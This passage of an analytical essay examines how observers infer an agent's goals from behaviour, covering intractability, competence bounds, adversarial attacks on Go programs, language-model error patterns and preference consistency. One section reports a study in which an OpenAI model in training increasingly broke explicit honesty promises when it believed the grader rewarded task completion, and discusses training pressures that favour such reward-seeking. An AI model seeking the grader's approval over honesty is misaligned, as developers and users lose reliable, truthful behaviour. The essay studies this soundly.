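Ruling out a goal can also be much easier than confirming it. Suppose a courier in a straight corridor has parcels for three doors, one 2 steps to the right, one 3 steps to the left and one 8 steps to the right. The courier always goes to the nearest remaining door, and so walks 2 + 5 + 11 = 18 steps. Going left first would take 3 + 11 = 14. An observer who notices the 14-step route knows at once that the courier isn't optimal for the goal of delivering all three parcels in as few steps as possible. To confirm that a route is optimal, the observer has to exclude every alternative, and the number of possible orders grows from 6 with three doors to 2.4 × 10¹⁸ with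 20. In a straight corridor the observer can avoid checking them all, but no known shortcut makes the problem tractable for buildings in general.

### Acting as if the answer were known

One reply is that the agent doesn't have to compute anything. Friedman's billiards player makes good shots without solving equations, and psychologists have defended optimal models of the mind in the same way. Many of these models come from rational analysis, a method John Anderson introduced in 1990. The researcher specifies a mental ability's goal and environment, makes minimal assumptions about the mind's computational limits, and derives the best behaviour. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford argued that the assumptions about limits can sometimes be left out. They compared people to birds, which fly without knowing any aerodynamics, and argued that people can behave well without calculating what is best.

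In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) examined five things that "as if" might mean here and concluded that none of them avoids intractability.

The first reading is that some physical process produces the optimal behaviour without computing it. Some researchers have claimed that soap films quickly find the shortest network connecting a set of points, which is an NP-hard problem. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that such claims have never held up. A second reading is that the mind uses unconscious processes that look nothing like logic or probability theory. But NP-hardness applies to every kind of algorithm, including those that neural networks carry out.

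Evolution might have computed optimal behaviour in advance, but it would have had to solve the same intractable problem, and the results would have to fit in the brain. A table of the best actions for the grid with 50 items would have hundreds of times more entries than a human brain has connections between neurons.

The remaining readings are that people use rules of thumb or that they approximate the optimum. Both are plausible, but neither supports the claim that people's behaviour is optimal. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, object to the common practice of keeping an intractable theory and adding that people compute it with heuristics. The courier who goes to the nearest door is doing something different from finding the shortest route, so a theory that the courier finds the shortest route describes the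 wrong behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues recommend revising the theory until it describes something a mind could compute.

This is a strong objection to optimality as an explanation. It is weaker against Friedman, who asked only for good predictions, because a theory can predict well in easy cases even if no agent could behave optimally in hard ones. But the observer then needs to know which cases are easy. Under the "as if" defence, the agent doesn't have to calculate the optimal behaviour, but an observer who uses the theory to predict that behaviour still does. Similarly, an engineer who wants to predict a bird's flight from aerodynamic theory has to solve the equations, even though the bird doesn't.

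Optimal models are also useful even if nobody behaves optimally. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, suggests that researchers build them to find systematic differences between ideal and actual behaviour, which can reveal unknown limits of the mind. Comparing the 14-step route with the 18-step one could show how the courier plans. This is a good reason to study optimal behaviour, but the method works only where someone can compute that behaviour.

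### Hard problems with easy cases

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no method solves an NP-hard problem quickly on every input, but some methods may be fast on nearly all the inputs people care about. Fortnow notes in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that existing tools can often solve or closely approximate practical cases of NP-complete problems, including finding shortest tours. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (November 2026), he wrote that we are running out of real-world problems that would still need P = NP.

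When a problem is easier than it looks, the reason is often its structure. If only 3 of the grid's 50 items affect the robot's goal or its movements, the robot can ignore the other 47. That leaves 400 × 2³ = 3,200 states, which a computer can handle easily.

Theoretical results can also have little to do with practice. The simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs, moves from corner to corner of a many-sided shape. A second OpenAI result from November 2026 implies that a traditional version of the method, which visits only exact corners, can't run in polynomial time. But according to Huiberts, the smallest shape in the proof has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, and real implementations use tricks the traditional version leaves out.

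So a proof of intractability doesn't show that a particular agent fails to act optimally. A delivery firm with good software may well find the shortest tour every day, and an observer can reasonably assume that it does. The reply is much less convincing as a defence of assuming optimality everywhere, because some goals require solving the hard cases. Suppose someone will receive a prize for typing in the secret key that matches a published one. The published key determines the secret one, so the optimal policy is to type in the secret key at once. An observer who assumed optimality would predict that anyone who wanted the prize would win it immediately, but nobody will if the cipher is good. Fortnow makes an exception for breaking codes too.

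A problem that is easy for the agent may not be easy for the observer. The robot may know which 3 of the 50 items matter because it knows its own goal. An observer who doesn't know the goal may have to solve a small problem for each of the 19,600 ways to choose 3 items from 50. That is manageable, but if 10 items matter, there are about 10 billion ways to choose them.

### Getting close to the best

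An agent may only need to be nearly optimal, which is sometimes much easier. For example, finding the shortest tour through a set of points on a flat map is NP-hard, but polynomial-time methods can find a tour within any chosen percentage of the shortest length.

For other problems, even getting close to optimal is intractable. Suppose every rule in the switches example mentions three different switches. An agent sets the switches one at a time, then an inspector picks a rule at random and gives a reward of 1 if the setting satisfies it. This is a Markov decision process with a short description, and the expected return is the share of rules the setting satisfies. An agent that tosses a coin for each switch breaks any given rule with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, so its expected return is 7/8.

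Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed improvement on this, even when some setting satisfies every rule and the best return is therefore 1. An agent can achieve a regret of 0.125 without thinking, but if P ≠ NP, no efficient method can guarantee 0.12. Like the others, this theorem is about how methods perform as problems grow, and an ordinary solver would quickly find the best setting for 50 switches. Still, it shows that assuming nearly optimal behaviour can be as demanding as assuming optimal behaviour.

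Like other competence assumptions, near-optimality is a weak basis for predicting actions, because a tour within 1 per cent of the shortest length may visit the doors in a completely different order from the shortest tour.

### Comparing an agent with policies that someone can find

A competence bound that limits regret to ε has the same problems. In the hardest environments, it may be impossible to build an agent whose regret stays within a small ε. The observer may also be unable to calculate J(π∗), and so unable to apply the bound. Kim and colleagues' method for combining imperfect demonstrators, for example, needs an inequality for every state and action, which makes it infeasible for the grid with 50 items.

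The observer can instead compare the agent with a list Π of policies that are available to test:

max over π′ in Π of J(π′) − J(π) ≤ ε

No policy on the list does better than the optimal one, so the shortfall on the left can't exceed the agent's true regret. If the observer's bound on regret is correct, this test will never rule out the agent's true goal. In the corridor with three doors, the 14-step route shows that the courier wasted at least 4 steps. An observer who allows a loss of 3 can therefore rule out the goal of delivering the parcels as quickly as possible, without knowing whether 14 is the minimum. However, a poor list rules out fewer goals. Kosoy's comparison with chance, Yudkowsky's efficiency and regret in hindsight also don't require the best policy, and each uses its own standard of comparison.

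The list of policies to compare with the agent has to be explicit. Comparing the agent with every policy simple enough to write down would mean finding the best small policy, which *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows is at least NP-hard when states are partly hidden. Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal programs have a similar difficulty, because knowing that a best program exists doesn't mean anyone can find it.

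Calculating the exact expected return of even one small policy is hard in the same setting, but an estimate of that return is usually good enough. If the observer has a simulator, about 10,000 runs will normally give a policy's success rate to within one percentage point, however many states there are. Simulation works less well when the return depends on rare disasters, because 10,000 runs will probably miss a one-in-a-million event.

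Comparing an agent with the best available players can give a different result later, even if the agent hasn't changed. Before anyone had built a stronger Go program, an observer making this comparison would have found no shortfall in AlphaGo's play, but would have found a large one after including AlphaZero.

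## How today's AI systems differ from optimal agents

An observer who measures an agent's shortfall learns how much it loses overall, but not in which situations. The assumptions about behaviour differ in where they place the losses:

| Assumption | Mistakes that lose little | Mistakes that lose a lot | The same situation again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Never | Never | Another best action |
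| Random error | Common | Rare | A fresh chance of error |
| Limited planning | Where the better action is hard to find | Where the better action is hard to find | Often the same mistake |
| Competence | Possible | Possible, if rare enough | No prediction |

Unlike an optimal agent, a competent agent can ignore small differences in value and fail badly in rare situations. Suppose a courier counts as competent if it loses at most 0.01 in value per delivery on average. Over 1,000 deliveries, it could lose 0.01 on each, or lose 10 on one and nothing on the rest. In the second case, someone who watched a hundred deliveries would probably see only perfect ones.

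### Chess endgames

When only a few chess pieces are left, a computer can find the best move in every position by retrograde analysis, which works backwards from the end of the game. The computer starts with every checkmate position and marks the positions from which the attacker can reach one of these in a single move. It then marks those in which every move by the defender leads to a marked position, and so on. For king and queen against king, the exact solution in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) covers 144,508 states.

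An endgame tablebase is a database of such solutions. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains that a program that looks up its moves in a tablebase plays perfectly. An ordinary chess engine finds strong moves, but in most positions it can't guarantee that they are the best.

According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the correct line in an endgame is sometimes highly artificial, with counterintuitive moves. Part of the reason may be that an optimal player acts on differences that hardly anyone else would care about. If a win is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, mate in 10 steps is worth 0.904 and mate in 11 is worth 0.895. An optimal player always chooses the faster mate, even if it takes a series of strange moves, while a competent player can ignore a difference of 0.009. Without discounting, the two mates are worth the same, so choosing the slower one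 isn't a mistake. Even an observer with a perfect tablebase therefore can't count a player's errors without first deciding what the player is aiming for.

*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming* shows that a small neural network can express a perfect mating policy for the chess endings of king and queen or king and rook against king, but only if the solved distances to mate are built into it. Nobody has these distances for the whole of chess.

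An observer can still check a chess engine's evaluations for contradictions. If we swap the colours in a position and turn the board round, the player to move has the same prospects. An engine that values the two positions differently must be wrong about at least one of them, even if nobody knows which. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applied logical checks to chess engines and found that Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine built on a neural network, failed several. These failures show that Leela's evaluations are not perfect, though an engine can misjudge a position and still choose the right move.

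### A weak spot in superhuman Go programs

Rare failures matter much more when an opponent goes looking for them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then a state-of-the-art Go program. Their programs won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it to win consistently without a computer's help.

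Boltzmann rationality describes KataGo's mistakes against this attack poorly. It treats the most serious mistakes as the least likely and each mistake as independent of the others, but people could learn the attack only because KataGo kept losing to it. Limited search isn't an obvious explanation either. It allows for repeated mistakes, but the people who exploited the weakness examined far fewer positions than KataGo did.

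The competence assumption is compatible with the blunders themselves. Suppose a weak spot comes up in one ordinary game in 10,000 and always turns a win into a loss. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the weak spot lowers the program's average result by only 0.0002. Against an opponent that wins 97 per cent of the time by steering towards the weak spot, the program's average result is −0.94. The program's policy is the same in both cases, but its environment, which includes the opponent, has changed. Anyone who calls a program competent therefore has to specify against which opponents. Perfect play needs no such qualification, because it achieves at least the best result that can be guaranteed from the starting position, whoever the opponent is.

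KataGo's defenders trained it against the attack, but Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted. The programs date from 2022, so the result shows that superhuman play and gross blunders can coexist, not how strong Go programs are now. Richens and colleagues' small agents were similarly uneven, with low average regret but complete failure at some goals.

### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

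The best evidence on the pattern of current language models' errors comes from questions that most people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 families of four closely related questions, some in text and some about pictures. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them. At least three of four people had to answer the first question in each family correctly. The researchers gave every question to 18 models six times and estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a family's four questions four times.

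The last column of this table shows the single-try rate raised to the 16th power, which is what that figure would be if every try had the same independent chance of success.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries | All 16, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
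| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

All the models are much less reliable than their single-try scores suggest, but much more reliable than they would be if their errors were random, because the errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra has a 97.9 per cent chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries, barely above its single-try score, so trying again almost never helps. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in the 16-try score came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from those it got wrong only sometimes. An observer would need to include both random error and fixed weaknesses to describe this pattern.

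The weak spots are also narrow. For each of the twelve best models, 61 to 85 per cent of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong tries, so testing only the other three would have given little warning.

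Limited computation explains some of the errors that today's AI systems make. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its 16-try score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on vision questions. Mistakes in visual perception made up about 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and longer reasoning would not fix most of them. Other errors look like habits. In about 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a puzzle whose wording the researchers had changed.

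Human intuition is a bad guide to which questions models will get wrong. People did worst on the mathematical and language questions and best on the visual ones, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. An observer who assumes that a model, like a person, will make fewer mistakes on easier questions therefore needs to specify whether those questions are easier for people or for the model.

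Some failures may reflect a model's goals rather than a lack of ability. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer in 1.6 per cent of tries, and counting these refusals as correct would raise its 16-try score from 63.0 to about 67 per cent. The benchmark measures correct answers, but the model may have been trying to avoid harm and misjudging where that goal applied.

The scores are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. But most of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the weaknesses weren't limited to the panel. The pattern of errors is also more informative here than their frequency, and it fits a competent agent with gaps better than an optimal agent with a little noise.

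### More consistent preferences

Models might still be getting closer to maximisers as they improve. If so, one would expect their preferences to become more consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this with 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer and presenting the pair in both orders. They then fitted a random utility model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x):

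P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the averages are the same. If x is better by 1 on average and both spreads are 0.5, the model should prefer x about 92 per cent of the time. This formula closely resembles the Boltzmann formula, but it uses normal noise instead of Gumbel noise.

The fit improved as models became larger. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1 per cent of triples for the largest models, compared with the 25 per cent that coin tosses would produce. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named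 the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

The first results are good evidence that the answers follow a ranking. The last result is weaker evidence of maximising, since a maximiser with that utility function would score 100 per cent. The method also hides one kind of inconsistency. A model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all the outcomes, because the researchers combined the answers from both orders of the options.

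A consistent ranking can conflict with a model's answers elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they note that the same model may deny this preference when asked directly. The fitted utilities can't show which answers reflect the model's goal. The models tested are now old, so the trend with size matters more than the scores.

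### Less consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reached a conclusion that seems to point the other way. They ask whether a model that fails does so by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things on different occasions. To separate the two, they give the same model the same task at least 30 times and split its error:

error = bias² + variance

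incoherence = variance / error

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. One always gets the same fifth of the questions wrong, so all its error is bias and its incoherence is 0. The other gets each question right four times in five. With squared error, one of the versions Hägele and colleagues tried, its incoherence is 0.8. The average score alone wouldn't distinguish the two models.

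They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about safety. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Task difficulty could explain this, since harder tasks usually take longer, so the researchers also compared the longer half of a model's answers to each science question with the shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but variance made up a substantially larger share of the error in the longer half.

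Model size had mixed effects. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy. They also trained small networks to copy a simple optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the networks improved more quickly at identifying the right target than at moving towards it consistently.

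Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will often resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements support a narrower claim, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, and that share can rise even as variance falls. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, made up of 0.20 variance and 0.20 bias², and a larger model has an error of 0.10, made up of 0.08 variance and 0.02 bias². Incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent, although the larger model has less of both kinds of error and is closer to optimal by ordinary measures.

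Variance is also easier to reduce than bias when a model can try again. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions in groups of up to 32, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size while the bias stayed the same. For a model whose error is 80 per cent variance, averaging 16 answers would remove three-quarters of the error. The researchers recognise that many actions in the world can't be undone and repeated, so averaging won't help an agent that has already deleted the wrong file.

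They also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, in which each step depends on the state left by the previous ones, and systems that optimise a fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all such systems. This is a reasonable argument against expecting exact optimisation to arise by accident. It is a weaker argument against competence, because systems that come within some margin of the optimum are not vanishingly rare in the same sense, and training doesn't pick systems at random.

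### Why the two studies can both be right

Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's choices between described outcomes fit a single ranking, while Hägele and colleagues measured whether a model makes the same mistakes each time it attempts a task. A model can rank 500 outcomes without contradiction and still write a different faulty program on every attempt.

Neither study measured whether a model takes the best available action for its own goal. An agent with consistent preferences may still fail to find the action that leads to what it prefers. Low error isn't enough either, because Shah's tic-tac-toe program, which plays from a table of moves, makes no errors until someone reverses the rules. An agent can also have a high error because it is acting optimally for another goal. For example, a courier secretly paid to delay the post might plan every detour perfectly, but the employer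 would record each one as a mistake.

Language models can also fall short for lack of effort, as they did with Everitt and colleagues' toy blocks. In such cases, we would reach different conclusions about how close a model is to a maximiser depending on whether we looked at its abilities, its preferences or its actions.

### Seeking the grader's approval

The possibility of another goal matters in practice for models trained by reinforcement learning. An automated grader scores their answers during training, and a model may learn to aim for high scores instead of what its developers wanted. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that the two goals lead to identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. More data of the same kind can't resolve this ambiguity.

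They resolve it by changing what the model believes:

1. They generate thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents about a harmless choice, such as two ways of writing the same loop in Python. In one set, the grader favours the first way and users favour the second. In another set, the preferences are the other way round.
2. They train one copy of the model on each set.
3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses the first way.
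4. They subtract the second copy's rate from the first's. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

In an early version, the documents described only one authority, and the models often inferred that the others must agree with it. When the documents describe two authorities who disagree, the models can't assume those two agree. To check the method, the researchers trained separate versions of an open model to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please.

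They then applied it to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at several points in a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and breaking it to finish the job. Earlier in training, it broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if, according to the documents, the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent if the grader rewarded honesty. Late in training, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the effect of what the grader supposedly rewarded had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers, but its choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

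This is good evidence that training can make a model's behaviour depend more on one particular goal. It isn't evidence of optimality, because the gap measures which goal the model favours, not how well the model achieves it. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something a model does in certain kinds of task, and don't claim that it governs all the model's behaviour. These versions lacked the safety training that OpenAI's released models go through.

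The result is more consistent with *The Hot Mess of AI* than it may seem. Breaking a promise 87 per cent of the time is a consistent error from the developers' point of view, so it would count mostly as bias. But Hägele and colleagues say that their tasks involved no meaningful mismatch between what training rewarded and what the developers intended. They expect bias to dominate where such a mismatch exists, because more capable models would reduce the other sources of error but not that one. Højmark and colleagues created such a mismatch. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* takes a position between the two, describing current misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like an effort to score well.

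### Why training might favour a general strategy

Researchers have begun to ask which features of training make such strategies spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. The toy model in *Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In this model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very improbable.

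Suppose training consists of 1,000 successful episodes. If they all come from one environment, a habit that suits that environment can be reinforced all 1,000 times, and the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards has no advantage over it. If the episodes are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local habit is reinforced only ten times, while the general strategy can still be reinforced up to 1,000 times. The general strategy has this advantage only if a model that learns to think about its grader in one environment also does so in others.

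This kind of training pressure could make models more like maximisers in one respect, by replacing many local habits with a single aim, but it does much less to remove their weaknesses. A mistake that occurs in one training episode in a million hardly affects the average reward, so it can survive while the model's overall strategy spreads through training. Someone can later expose the mistake by creating the situation that triggers it.

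## How far a wrong assumption distorts the inferred goal

When an agent makes a mistake that the behavioural model doesn't allow for, the observer takes it as evidence of a different goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine both an agent's goal and its shortcomings, however much of it the observer sees. The observer therefore can't solve the problem by assuming nothing about how well the agent acts and inferring both from what it does.

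They use the word "planner" for everything that links a goal to behaviour, including skill, habits and errors. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so a planner and a reward function explain an observed policy π if

p(R) = π

Suppose a courier wants to deliver a parcel to the red door but has a map with the two doors swapped, and so turns right. All the explanations in this table fit what the courier would do in every situation:

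| Explanation | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong map | Takes the shortest route on the faulty map | 10 for the red door, −1 per step |
| Wrong map, reversed | Uses the same map, but seeks penalties and avoids rewards | −10 for the red door, +1 per step |
| Rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the courier does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the courier does, 0 for anything else |
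| Indifferent | Follows a fixed list of actions, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

All five explanations make the same predictions about the courier, so watching it in new environments can't distinguish them, though this often reduces ordinary ambiguity. But the right way to help the courier depends on which explanation is true. If the courier has the wrong map, a helper should point to the left. If the courier is rational and just likes acting this way, the helper should do nothing. If the reward is reversed, the helper should keep the parcel away from the red door.

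Every reward function fits the courier's behaviour, because the indifferent planner produces the same policy whatever the reward. A helper who doesn't know the goal also can't guarantee low regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible. For example, if one turn is worth 1 and the other −1, and the helper doesn't know which is which, it can't guarantee a better result than tossing a coin, which has an expected regret of 1 out of a possible 2.

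### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. A program that contains the courier's planner and reward function needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce the policy. Given a program for the policy, a few more instructions turn it into the indifferent planner. Therefore

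K(indifferent) ≤ K(π) + c ≤ K(wrong map) + c′

where c and c′ are small numbers that don't depend on how complicated the behaviour is. Similar arguments apply to the rational and anti-rational explanations.

If a courier's turns through a building with 1,000 junctions all follow from its faulty map and its goal of reaching the red door, a short program can work out the turns from the map and the goal. The indifferent planner can use that program as its fixed rule, which is much shorter than a list of every turn. The red door is still in the explanation, but as part of the planner, and nothing marks it as what the courier wants. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity can't reliably distinguish a goal from its exact opposite.

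The inequality does not show whether the wrong-map explanation is slightly simpler than the others or much more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is the more complex one, because it has to state which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would need a number for each such case. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

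This part of the argument is plausible but unproved, and it is less convincing for the courier, whose only error is one swapped label. The main conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if the wrong-map explanation is a few instructions shorter, that is a weak reason to prefer it, and the reason gets no stronger as the observer sees more behaviour. The difference in length also depends on the choice of programming language.

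Other ways of measuring simplicity don't solve the problem. Taking a program's running time into account gives much the same result. Requiring only the reward function to be simple doesn't exclude the indifferent explanation, whose reward is zero everywhere, and requiring only the planner to be simple doesn't exclude the rational explanation.

### Where the missing information can come from

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the goal or the planner that the observer cannot establish from any amount of behaviour. Optimality and Boltzmann rationality are both examples. People must make such assumptions too, since they often agree about when someone else is making a mistake.

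Even a bound on the agent's losses excludes some explanations. The anti-rational planner loses as much as possible at every step, so any reasonable bound rules it out. But the courier loses nothing under a reward of zero, or under a reward for doing whatever the courier does, so to exclude those rewards an observer must also restrict which goals are considered.

Evidence about how an agent makes its decisions can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house of kings and tens. Only two particular cards would give Bob a better hand, but he has been betting very confidently. Instead of folding, Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he will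 win, and want to flatter him by letting him win a lot of money. The call fits both explanations, even though her goals in them are exact opposites.

If Alice were a computer program, someone could look for her goal in the code. If the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above half, it is playing for money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below half, it is playing for Bob to win. However, this method works only if the parts of the program do what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain don't come with names. Researchers who probe language models have a similar difficulty, because they must decide what a pattern of activations represents.

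The remaining option is to study the agent first on tasks where its goal is known. An observer who sees the courier turn right with a parcel labelled "red door" can learn about the faulty map, then allow for it when the label is hidden. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β this way. The approach works only if the agent makes the same kinds of mistakes when its goal is unknown.

### Learning biases from data

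*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* tested this approach on simulated agents. Its motivating example is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes people err at random can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late, but an observer who knows that people tend to underestimate how long tasks take can make that distinction.

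The agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were optimal, and some looked only a short way ahead. Others were overconfident or underconfident about whether their moves would succeed. Two more types overvalued immediate rewards. The naive type gave in to temptation on the way to a larger reward, while the sophisticated type took a detour to avoid it. The researchers also made a version of each agent that chose its actions with Boltzmann noise.

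The researchers used a neural network as the planner and trained it in two ways. In the first, they trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind 1,000 more. In the second, which used no known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent and left it unchanged.

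The table shows how much true reward someone would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. Each figure is an average over six types of agent.

| Planner used for the inference | Agents without noise | Agents with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learned from a starting point of optimality | 87% | 86% |

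Learning helped mainly because the observer didn't need to know in advance whether the agent was noisy. In most cases, an observer who guessed this correctly would have done about as well with a fixed assumption. The clearest exceptions were the noisy agents that overvalued immediate rewards. For these, learning from known rewards scored nearly 99 per cent, compared with about 76 per cent for assuming Boltzmann rationality.

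The network was also a rather poor planner. When the agent was optimal, the researchers recovered 98 per cent of the maximum reward with an exact planning method, compared with 86 to 89 per cent with the learned planners. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the agent's biases. That is fair for the networks of 2019, but it is weak evidence of how much accuracy a modern network would lose.

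Without the initial training on optimal behaviour, acting on the inferred rewards achieved only 2.6 per cent of the maximum reward. Yet when the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, this version predicted 72 per cent of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version with the initial training. It had found a combination of planner and reward that fitted the behaviour better but got the goal almost completely wrong, the kind of failure that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes. Accurate predictions therefore do not show that an observer has found the right goal.

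### Inverting the wrong model

Most observers don't try to learn the planner. They choose a fixed behavioural model, knowing that it is only roughly right, and hope that the inferred goal will be roughly right too. Skalse and Abate worked out when this hope is justified. In their framework, the agent has a true reward function R∗ and acts according to one behavioural model, g, while the observer assumes another, f. The observer sees the policy g(R∗) and looks for a reward function R̂ that would explain it:

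f(R̂) = g(R∗)

The model f is robust to g if every R̂ found in this way is close enough to R∗, whatever R∗ is. The definition also requires that f give good answers when it is correct and that g never produce behaviour that is impossible under f. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate considered two standards for "close enough". The weaker requires R̂ and R∗ to make the same policies optimal, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

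Any error in the assumption of exact optimality leads to a wrong inference for some goal, even by the weaker standard. The assumption is that the actions an agent takes in each state are exactly the optimal ones. If this is false for some goal, then in at least one state an agent with that goal either takes an action that isn't optimal or never takes one that is. The observer will still infer a goal for which the observed actions are exactly the optimal ones, so the inferred goal must have different optimal policies from the true one. This can happen even if the agent loses nothing. If a courier can reach a door in four steps by going either left or right, and always goes left out of habit, the observer will conclude that left is better.

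Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality does much less harm by the weaker standard, because the observer identifies the best action as the one the agent takes most often. The inferred goal has the right optimal policies as long as, in every state, the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best actions most often, even if the agent's errors don't follow the Boltzmann formula. For example, suppose β is 1 and turning left is better by 2 for a courier with a parcel for the red door. The formula predicts that the courier will turn left 88 per cent of the time. If the courier turns left only 60 per cent of the time, the observer will infer that turning left is better by only 0.41, but will still know which turn is better.

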